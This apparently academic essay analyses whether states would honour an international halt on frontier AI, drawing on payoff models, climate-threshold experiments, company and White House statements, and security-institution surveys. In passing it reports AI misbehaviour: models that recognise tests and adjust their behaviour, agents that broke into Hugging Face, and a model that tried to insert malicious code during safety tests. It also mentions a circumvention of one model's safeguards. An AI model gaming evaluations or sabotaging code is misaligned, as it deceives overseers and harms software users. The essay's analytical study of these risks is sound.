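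Roussel and colleagues expect a similar change in a race that unfolds over time. They suggest that pausing would make sense for a state until getting ahead of its rival became worth more to it than further safety work. If both states can predict when that will happen, each has a reason to end its pause just before the other does.

Safety research won't necessarily lower p, however. It may show that the problem is harder than people thought, as Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents did. Better methods for detecting misalignment could make a government more worried, at least until someone found a way to correct it. So during a halt, research into how models fail may do more to preserve restraint than research into how to contain them, although both are needed.

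Leaders may also believe in progress that has not happened. Rendall and his co-authors note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior, so a model that tests well may not be safe. They worry that apparent success would make governments complacent, and compare this with nuclear deterrence, which people have come to treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet.

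Rendall and his co-authors favor joint safety research because it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But it would also make both states less afraid to defect. The research may still be worthwhile, since it would make a broken halt less dangerous, but the states would need something else to discourage defection, such as stronger inspections and penalties, or an agreement made at the outset on when and how they would resume development together.

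### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

A state may accept that AI will become uncontrollable at some level of capability without knowing what that level is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), using laboratory experiments with students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges.

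When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became almost inevitable. Players still promised to contribute, but gave much less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135 chips. The last player can save €6 by contributing nothing instead of 15 chips, but would then lose more than €15. If the threshold is uncertain and the pool already holds more than 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the contributor, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip may cost €1. The group gains €2 from the chip, but each player would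 rather someone else paid for it.

Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. With the first experiment's payoffs, a player gains from contributing the last €1 chip needed to make the group safe only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, so narrowing it from 100 chips to 50 would not be enough. If AI is similar, better tests for dangerous capabilities might do little to increase cooperation until they can locate the danger quite precisely.

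But the comparison with AI is loose. Cooperation failed in the experiments because ten people shared the cost of preventing a catastrophe and each had little influence on the outcome. A great power that secretly trains frontier AI may cause a loss of control by itself, so it has more reason to think its conduct matters. The experiments also had no equivalent of winning the AI race, and students playing for a few euros may behave differently from governments facing extinction. The result probably applies best to a halt with many members, each tempted to commit small violations.

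For a state acting alone, uncertainty can either encourage or discourage defection. Suppose a defector could take up to 100 further steps in training, and control is equally likely to fail at any one of them. The state gains 0.1 from each safe step and loses 5 if control fails. If it knew which step was dangerous, it would stop just before it. Since it doesn't know, it compares the gain from the first step, about 0.1, with a 1% chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 0.05. The first step is therefore worth taking. The same reasoning justifies the next 48, so the state accepts a 49% chance of losing control overall.

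If the harm from loss of control is 20 instead, the first step carries an expected harm of 0.2 and the state never starts. This state would be more likely to defect if it knew where the danger lay, because it could safely train up to that point. So uncertainty about where the danger lies strengthens a halt when states fear loss of control very much, and weakens it when their fear is moderate.

A trigger capability gives states a visible line, but crossing it does not necessarily cause a disaster. A state that secretly trains a slightly stronger model and sees no sign of trouble may conclude that the next step is safe too. Inspectors can give states a reason not to cross the line by attaching a penalty to the trigger itself, which states can anticipate even if nobody knows at what point models become dangerous.

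## The gap between company and government estimates of the risk

In 2026, some of the people building frontier AI in the United States said publicly that it might kill everyone. President Donald Trump said the dangers they described wouldn't happen. Only governments can keep or break a halt between states, so premise 3 depends on what officials believe. But AI companies are also racing each other, and their conduct is some evidence of what people do when they believe in a shared risk and their rivals keep going.

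### What company leaders and staff have said

The July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures when Willison wrote about it, calls for the means to slow down but not for a slowdown, so someone who thinks the risk is small could sign it. Some signers were far more alarmed. Axios quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

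The best-known estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned in protest, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). His estimate was a personal view about future systems, and he called the risk from present models low, according to the British radio station Gaydio. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported other estimates that week of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

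On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

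Under what Amodei calls pacing, which is much less than a halt, companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and on governments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, though they might need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

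Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply and remarks that the two men agree on little. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of them, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

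Agreeing on what to limit was harder. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they wanted to measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Governments would face the same dispute over a halt triggered by capability, and they trust each other less than the companies do.

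### What the companies have done

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this and other voluntary steps as a demonstration of the rules he wants Congress to pass. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the decision.

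Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve model capabilities to teams working on safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to research better ones.

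Anthropic's restraint has limits, though. Its smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Amodei's footnotes, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The two models it released on November 9, eight weeks after the call to slow down, are still on sale. According to Gaydio, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

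### What the US government has said and done

Trump answered Amodei's first essay within a day. He told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving details, and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. A day later he called the matter "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

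He had taken the same position in May. According to a June report in Fortune (2026), he canceled the signing of an order on government review of new models because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed in June let companies decide whether to have their models reviewed.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it.

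Neither man gave a probability in these remarks. A president who wants to reassure voters or bargain with China has reason to sound surer than he is, so "won't happen" may not mean he puts the risk at zero. Official estimates are scarce in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned, describes the disagreement among experts without settling on a figure for loss of control. Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to the British prime minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger when he called for a new multinational treaty on AI in September.

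The administration has acted more cautiously than it has spoken. In June it used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks. It feared misuse, specifically that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. But on September 29, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that also covers alignment. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training, prevent them from breaking into systems in unintended ways, and have both an outside auditor and a committee of the board check the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

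Other American politicians sound more like Amodei. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement and called for mandatory rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lawmakers behind three state laws called the year's incidents a "warning shot". Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but also feared losing the American lead. So the widest gap is between the companies and the White House. That is bad for a halt, because the White House would probably decide whether to keep or break it.

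### The same halt at 10% and at 1%

Suppose losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good. The break-even risk is then about 9.1%. The table shows what defecting from a halt is worth to states with different risk estimates, if the rival has stopped and winning is worth 1.

| Estimated chance of loss of control | Value of defecting | Loss of control deters the state if it is worse than |
|---|---|---|
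| 14% | −0.54 | 6 wins |
| 10% | −0.10 | 9 wins |
| 7% | 0.23 | 13 wins |
| 1% | 0.89 | 99 wins |

A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10% would rather not do what the halt forbids, so it would need no penalty to comply, provided it trusted its rival. A government that puts the risk at 1% would be giving up an almost certain prize. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a defector, deterring that government would take a penalty of about 1.8 times the value of winning.

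Hubinger's 10% isn't quite the figure the calculation requires, so a government could accept it and still break the halt. The 10% covers the whole decade, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If he thought there was a 70% chance that somebody would, the risk once it was built would be about 14%. But his figure also assumes that companies are racing, as they are now. If half of the 14% came from haste, a state that proceeded alone and slowly would face a risk of about 7%, which is low enough for it to defect.

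The size of the loss is just as unsettled. Hubinger warns that everyone could die. The nearer danger in Amodei's September essay is a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. It might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a great power could survive, though he expects the scale to grow as AI improves. An official who hears both warnings has to work out which one the companies are asking the country to act on.

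### Whether the companies know more

One explanation for the gap is that the companies work with unreleased models and have seen things officials haven't. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. Sacks partly accepted this explanation when he told the companies that if their unreleased models were scary enough, he supported a decision to slow down.

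Inside access can't fully explain the gap. Much of the evidence that moved Amodei is public, including the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of recent progress, and the prediction officials most doubt is about systems that don't exist yet. Working at Anthropic gives Hubinger a better view of how models are trained and how badly the tools for checking them perform, which should give his judgment some weight, but it doesn't let him observe a superintelligence. Huang's doubts and the long-standing disagreement among AI researchers also suggest that people with comparable access have reached different conclusions.

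If private knowledge were the main cause, showing officials the evidence should narrow the gap. Trump signed the accord soon after the companies' warnings, which supports this, but only weakly, because he conceded very little by signing. Giving evaluators the same access as employees would be a better test, at least if they reported to governments. If the report is accurate, the refusal to let the UK institute test a model before release was unhelpful, because a company that wants governments to share its fears needs to let them see the evidence.

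### Suspicion of commercial motives

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the leading companies. He also doubted that the wish to slow down was purely altruistic, because an AI company could face enormous damages claims if its product enabled a serious cyberattack. Critics of the industry are also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was about to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But his conclusion, that someone other than the companies should set the pace, was nearly the opposite of Sacks's.

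The suspicion is reasonable, but several facts fit it poorly. A slowdown that froze the companies' current ranking would suit Anthropic and hurt the companies trailing it, yet Altman and Musk supported the idea, though all of them might still gain at the expense of newcomers. Amodei also makes two requests that would be odd from someone trying to escape lawsuits or shut out rivals with a single weak federal rule. He wants companies to remain liable in court when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these passages with approval.

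Trump and Sacks disagree about why the leading AI companies are asking for regulation. Sacks thinks they would profit from it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right that the rules would bankrupt these companies, their request is more credible, because they probably aren't making it for money.

An official who distrusts the companies also has more reason to ignore their warnings than to conclude that the risk is low. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, in which case the risk is 10%, and an 80% chance that there is no danger. The official's overall estimate is then 2%. If companies would be equally likely to issue a warning in either case, a warning leaves the estimate at 2%. If they would issue one 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 30%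 of the time when there is none, a warning raises the estimate to about 4.3%. This is still less than half the break-even risk, so even a fairly trusting official would need better evidence than company warnings to reach that level.

Liability deserves more attention than Sacks gives it. A company that slows down because it might have to pay for the damage behaves as the reply predicts a state would, since its expected loss offsets its gain. But a state doesn't face liability in court, so its loss has to come from the AI system itself or from a penalty written into the agreement.

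### Mixed messages

The companies' statements can also look inconsistent. In January, Amodei warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and criticized people who had called for extreme actions during 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", while the head of his alignment team put the chance of extinction above 10%.

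Most of this is less contradictory than it looks. Amodei explained what had changed between January and September, and he still opposes a full stop. His "very small" describes what careful developers could achieve, whereas Hubinger was predicting what will happen. Both can be right if the industry turns out not to be careful. Amodei objects to treating the odds as fixed because he thinks they depend on how people build AI.

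Anthropic's message to Washington about China creates a deeper tension. In an essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and must avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei calls stopping "undesirable" as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. These arguments imply that G and D, as defined earlier, are both large. Trump makes the same claim more bluntly when he says "whoever wins with AI wins." He and Amodei seem to disagree mostly about p, so an official who believes Anthropic about the value of winning but not about the risk arrives at Trump's position.

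Of the three explanations, this one probably best accounts for how easily officials can dismiss the warnings, because they need to reject only the less welcome half of what the companies tell them. Superior knowledge explains less, because the disputed claims are about the future. Suspicion of motives explains the tone of the replies better than their substance, since Trump had prioritized the American lead months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The institutions officials work in may also give them reasons to discount the risk.

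### Building at 10%

People who believe in a risk of 10% or more have kept building frontier AI, which is the biggest difficulty for the reply. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he gave his estimate. Pachocki signed the July statement and wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but he remained OpenAI's chief scientist. If the fear of losing control restrained people as the strong reply suggests, it should have restrained these people first.

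The companies say they stay in the race because of their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation Anthropic considers missing. This is the added-risk condition in ordinary language, since one company's leaving the race would remove almost none of the danger.

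The earlier inequality for joining a race shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company values winning at 1 and a rival's win at −1, and has a one in four chance of winning if nobody loses control. It estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it stays in the race and 9.5% if it leaves. It keeps building unless it considers a catastrophe more than 91 times as bad as winning is good. If it instead thought leaving would halve the risk to 5%, it would leave once it considered a catastrophe more than 10 times as bad, even though its estimate of the risk if it stays would still be 10%.

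Anthropic's founders went further and hoped to make the race safer by joining it. Amodei writes that the company "could reduce the overall risk from AI" by developing safety methods others could copy and by making careful practice a way to attract staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top. On that view, the risk the company adds is negative, and the company has the extra incentive that Tan calls a saviour premium.

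Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's estimate of its added risk. He argues that a leading company that draws others toward better safety practices also draws them toward superintelligence, and he considers the practices that Anthropic presents as the "top" woefully inadequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that some safety researchers have broken with the company because they believe it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can improve others' practices without leading, though less strongly. If the critics are right, Anthropic's added risk is positive, although the company estimates that it is negative.

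AI companies may also be using competition as an excuse to continue development. The people who run them stand to gain money, influence and interesting work, and they would presumably mention competition whether or not it was their real reason. Their requests for regulation don't settle this, because in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma a company would welcome a rule that bound everybody. Only a company's conduct after its rivals had stopped would show which dilemma it faced, and no AI company has yet been in that position.

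That limits what the companies' conduct can show about states. It is good evidence that even a sincere and fairly large fear of losing control may not get anyone to stop while rivals are racing. It is much weaker evidence about what a state would do when its rivals are already observing a halt and the choice is between a 10% risk and none. It still matters during a halt, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating faces the same situation as the companies.

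States could be even less willing than companies to stand aside, because a company that falls behind loses business, while a state may fear for its survival. But a great power controls many of its own developers and can put far more at stake in an agreement than a company can. Unlike the companies, which are appealing for a rule imposed on everyone, a great power has no higher authority to appeal to.

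### Evidence from the slowdown

The actions that followed the September essay are some evidence to the contrary. Anthropic delayed its next model before any law or agreement required it to, while other companies continued. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for an advance in its Gemini models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, Anthropic was risking about half of a typical lead.

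The actual sacrifice was probably smaller, since smaller-scale research went on and the company kept earning money from models already on sale. Part of the delay also serves the company directly, because better protection for the weights keeps competitors and foreign governments from stealing them. The company would want that even if it had no fear of losing control. Investors don't seem to have seen much of a sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although concurrent rumors that the company had found ways to defeat encryption may have affected the price.

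The delay is thus reasonable evidence for the weak reply, under which fear lowers the value of pressing ahead. It does little to support the strong reply, because Anthropic is still in the race. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But under the added-risk condition, the company has no selfish reason to keep that promise if others would carry on regardless. A person might still keep it because they didn't want to be the one who causes a disaster. Coxon may have resigned for that kind of reason, since he can't have expected his resignation to remove much of the danger. Governments have seldom shown such scruples about weapons, so a halt can't depend on their having scruples about AI.

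Amodei proposes a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research. Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may be extended, so the shorter period may partly reflect caution about an untried rule. But it also suggests that a company worried about the risk will accept much more restraint when its rivals are bound too. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to extend its delay, and by then it should know whether any rivals have also slowed down.

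## Why security institutions give misalignment less weight

When Trump said the dangers of AI won't happen, he was disputing how likely loss of control is. An official can also accept a fairly high estimate and still give the danger little weight when making decisions. The Pentagon did something similar in the 1980s, when it accepted that nuclear winter was possible but saw no reason to change its policies.

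Suppose an official thinks defecting from a halt carries a 10% chance of losing control, values winning at 1, and would value the damage from losing control at 20 if an enemy caused it. If the official counts that damage in full, the expected loss is 2 and the expected gain is 0.9, so the official sticks to the halt. If the official counts damage from the country's own AI at only 40% of its full value, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and the official defects. Someone who counted the damage in full but put the risk at 4% would make the same choice.

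Better evidence of danger could change the mind of someone who puts the chance of loss of control at 4%, but it would be less likely to sway an official who already accepts 10%. Because the two behave alike, the most useful evidence about their reasons comes from people who have stated both how likely they think loss of control is and what they consider most important.

### A survey and a war game

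The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals between April 30 and July 15, 2026, before most of the summer's incidents became public. Most respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or more. But when ranking threats from advanced AI, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and only 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI.

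This may reflect a judgment about severity rather than a tendency to discount the risk. AI can operate outside human control without ruining a country, and only one respondent in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Someone who expects frequent but survivable failures can sensibly worry more about misuse. Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate, so they were evidently not dismissing it. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say the problem lies with the institutions, which have not acted on what their own experts believe. The respondents may be more worried than most officials, though, since over 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

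*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a war game about loss of control that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the first of two turns, somebody had hijacked vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide.

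In every run, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, and a central concern was whether China was involved. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, and in that case wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

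The focus on China is weak evidence of bias, because the right response depended on who was responsible. Once the players knew that AI agents were to blame, they took the danger seriously, and many doubted that the government could respond effectively. But a government deciding whether to keep a halt would not have the certainty that the game gave them. The players were also never asked to give up a valuable capability to prevent the disaster.

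### A rival has intentions

Security agencies usually judge a threat by what an adversary can do and what it wants. A technical fault has no intent, so it fits poorly into this kind of analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) addresses this by examining AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control. In the RAND game, players wanted an analysis of the rogue agent's psychology and a way to communicate with it, which suggests they found the danger easier to think about when they could treat the agent as an adversary.

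An institution's mandate can have the same effect. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor how economic relations with China affect American security. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report. They argued that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favor. With that mandate, the commission was likely to describe AI as a contest with China, whatever its members privately thought about loss of control.

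A government may need to spend more on defending against a rival than against an equally likely accident, because a rival looks for weaknesses and changes its plans when it meets a defense, while a faulty valve fails in the same way however well people protect the rest of the plant. But this doesn't justify spending less on a capable misaligned AI system, which could also look for weaknesses and change its plans. Rendall and colleagues point out that it could do this without any hostility, if people stood in the way of its goals.

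### Control as a job for engineers

Officials discount the risk of misalignment when they accept that nobody can yet control very advanced AI but assume that engineers will solve the problem once the government provides enough money and secrecy. They then see the risk as temporary, unlike defeat by a rival. A belief that today's safeguards work is part of an official's estimate of the risk, not a reason for discounting it.

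The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", so it recognized how powerful the technology could be. Yet the two specific steps it recommended were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", which would give the project's orders priority over most others. Both steps would speed up development without addressing how to control the result.

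Some of the survey responses suggest the same attitude. When asked whether operators could detect a runaway AI agent, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48% of respondents said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that surveyed experts expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the main cause of problems such as loss of control. If they are right, much of the danger comes from weaknesses that security agencies already know how to fix.

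Treating control as an engineering problem is reasonable up to a point. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the danger by restricting where developers deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. An organization can take these steps without first understanding the system's goals. But a state racing for a military advantage wants AI that can act widely and quickly, so it has a strong reason to relax the restrictions.

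Money and secrecy may also help less than officials expect. Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to Stargate, a private data center project, whereas the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. A lack of funds is evidently not the main obstacle. Secrecy would prevent outsiders from reviewing the project.

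### Defeat as the worst outcome

During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red". Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Such officials may fully accept that loss of control would be terrible but think defeat would be just as bad, so in the terms used earlier, D is close to L.

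This should matter less during a halt, because a rival that has really stopped can't win. But it still matters if officials suspect the rival is cheating, and suspecting rivals is part of a security agency's work. In the earlier worked example, a state that considered defeat as bad as loss of control had to be about 98% sure its rival was complying. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to be that sure about a secretive government.

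In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, argues for offering far less. He thinks an agreement that constrained China's AI would be impossible to verify, and that China would probably not keep it. An official who agrees and considers defeat as bad as catastrophe has little reason to keep a halt, even if they think the risk from AI is high.

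Putting D close to L isn't absurd. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and his co-authors call this fear reasonable, but add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States. An official who counts permanent tyranny among the harms of losing should therefore also allow for some chance of it after winning, which lowers G.

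### Dangers without a precedent

Security leaders often have little choice about what gets their attention. Chorev and Predd (2025) recall in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's global commitments, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's plan to concentrate on China. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the trends behind such events, but a danger that has not yet caused a crisis has to compete with existing crises for their attention.

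Arms control has followed this pattern. McGuire observes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two governments signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Officials had known for years that nuclear war was possible, so the main effect of the crisis was probably to make them give the danger more weight.

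Familiar threats also have an agency responsible for them. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, cyberattacks and the misuse of models for weapons fit existing security frameworks and are easier to assign to someone than broader concerns about AI. This may explain why the summer's incidents got a quick response. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Although the underlying problem was control, the incident was a hack with an identifiable victim, which government already knew how to handle.

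Agencies receive many warnings of unprecedented disasters, and most come to nothing. They can't prepare for all of them, so asking for a precedent is an easy way to choose which to take seriously. Rendall and his co-authors quote the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people by hypothesis can't conceive of. They answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare became a real risk. Waiting for a precedent is sensible when a country can learn from the first disaster, but it is a bad rule for any loss of control that the country might not survive.

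### Wanting the capability

An institution that wants a technology has reason to emphasize the danger of others having it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

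The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Fortune (2026) reported that the department later let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

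Meanwhile, another part of the government apparently wanted more of this technology. Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency with offensive operations, which Goldstein presumes targeted China and Iran. An agency with that task can use a powerful hacking model itself, though the same model would be dangerous in foreign hands.

The order therefore treated danger as a reason for exclusive possession. This makes sense if the danger is misuse by foreigners, but a model that its owner can't control is no safer with American users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune, but AI researchers use the word in a different sense. Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had also cleared, later tried to insert malicious code into a real software project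 during the UK institute's tests.

However, the order doesn't prove that the department ignored misalignment. Export control law governs who may receive a technology, so it was a natural tool against misuse but would have been a poor one against a faulty model. The government also hasn't consistently tried to keep AI technology for itself. Rendall and his co-authors note that it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to win at any cost.

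Companies can add to the pressure on government. Rendall et al. compare the technology industry's warnings about China with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat when doing so served their interests. Officials who depend on these companies for technical advice may overestimate G and D even if they judge the risk of losing control correctly.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

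During the Second World War, American scientists faced a possible catastrophic accident while also fearing that Germany would build a nuclear bomb first. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

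The physicists had to work out whether fusion would release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, in which case the reaction could sustain itself. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 report, after the first bombs had exploded. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. In the least favorable case, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and they recommended further work.

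Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that any such probability had existed, because he considered ignition impossible. By Compton's account, a few scientists made the decision in secret.

By the break-even rule, a limit of three in a million fits someone who considers the disaster about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good. Compton's remark that Nazi slavery would be better than ending humanity is consistent with this, since it puts D far below L. A government with his priorities would keep to an AI halt at any risk estimate that experts now seriously discuss.

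This is the best evidence that people in a weapons program can give full weight to a danger that doesn't come from an enemy. But the calculation put the risk below Compton's limit, so nobody had to give up the bomb. We don't know whether he would have kept to that limit if the risk had been 1%, or whether the generals and the president would have let him.

AI also has no equivalent of Bethe's calculation, which could settle the question using known physics. Nobody can derive the chance of losing control of a future AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the project behind the survey, was inspired by Compton. Respondents who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more gave an estimate more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

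### Officials who do plan for it

Armed forces have practical reasons to care about control, because a weapon that its operators can't control can kill them or start a war that nobody ordered. A Pentagon standard, MIL-STD-882, requires the department to eliminate hazards where possible, minimize the rest and judge them against set limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the idea of an AI race is weakening such limits, and that less reliable systems could put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

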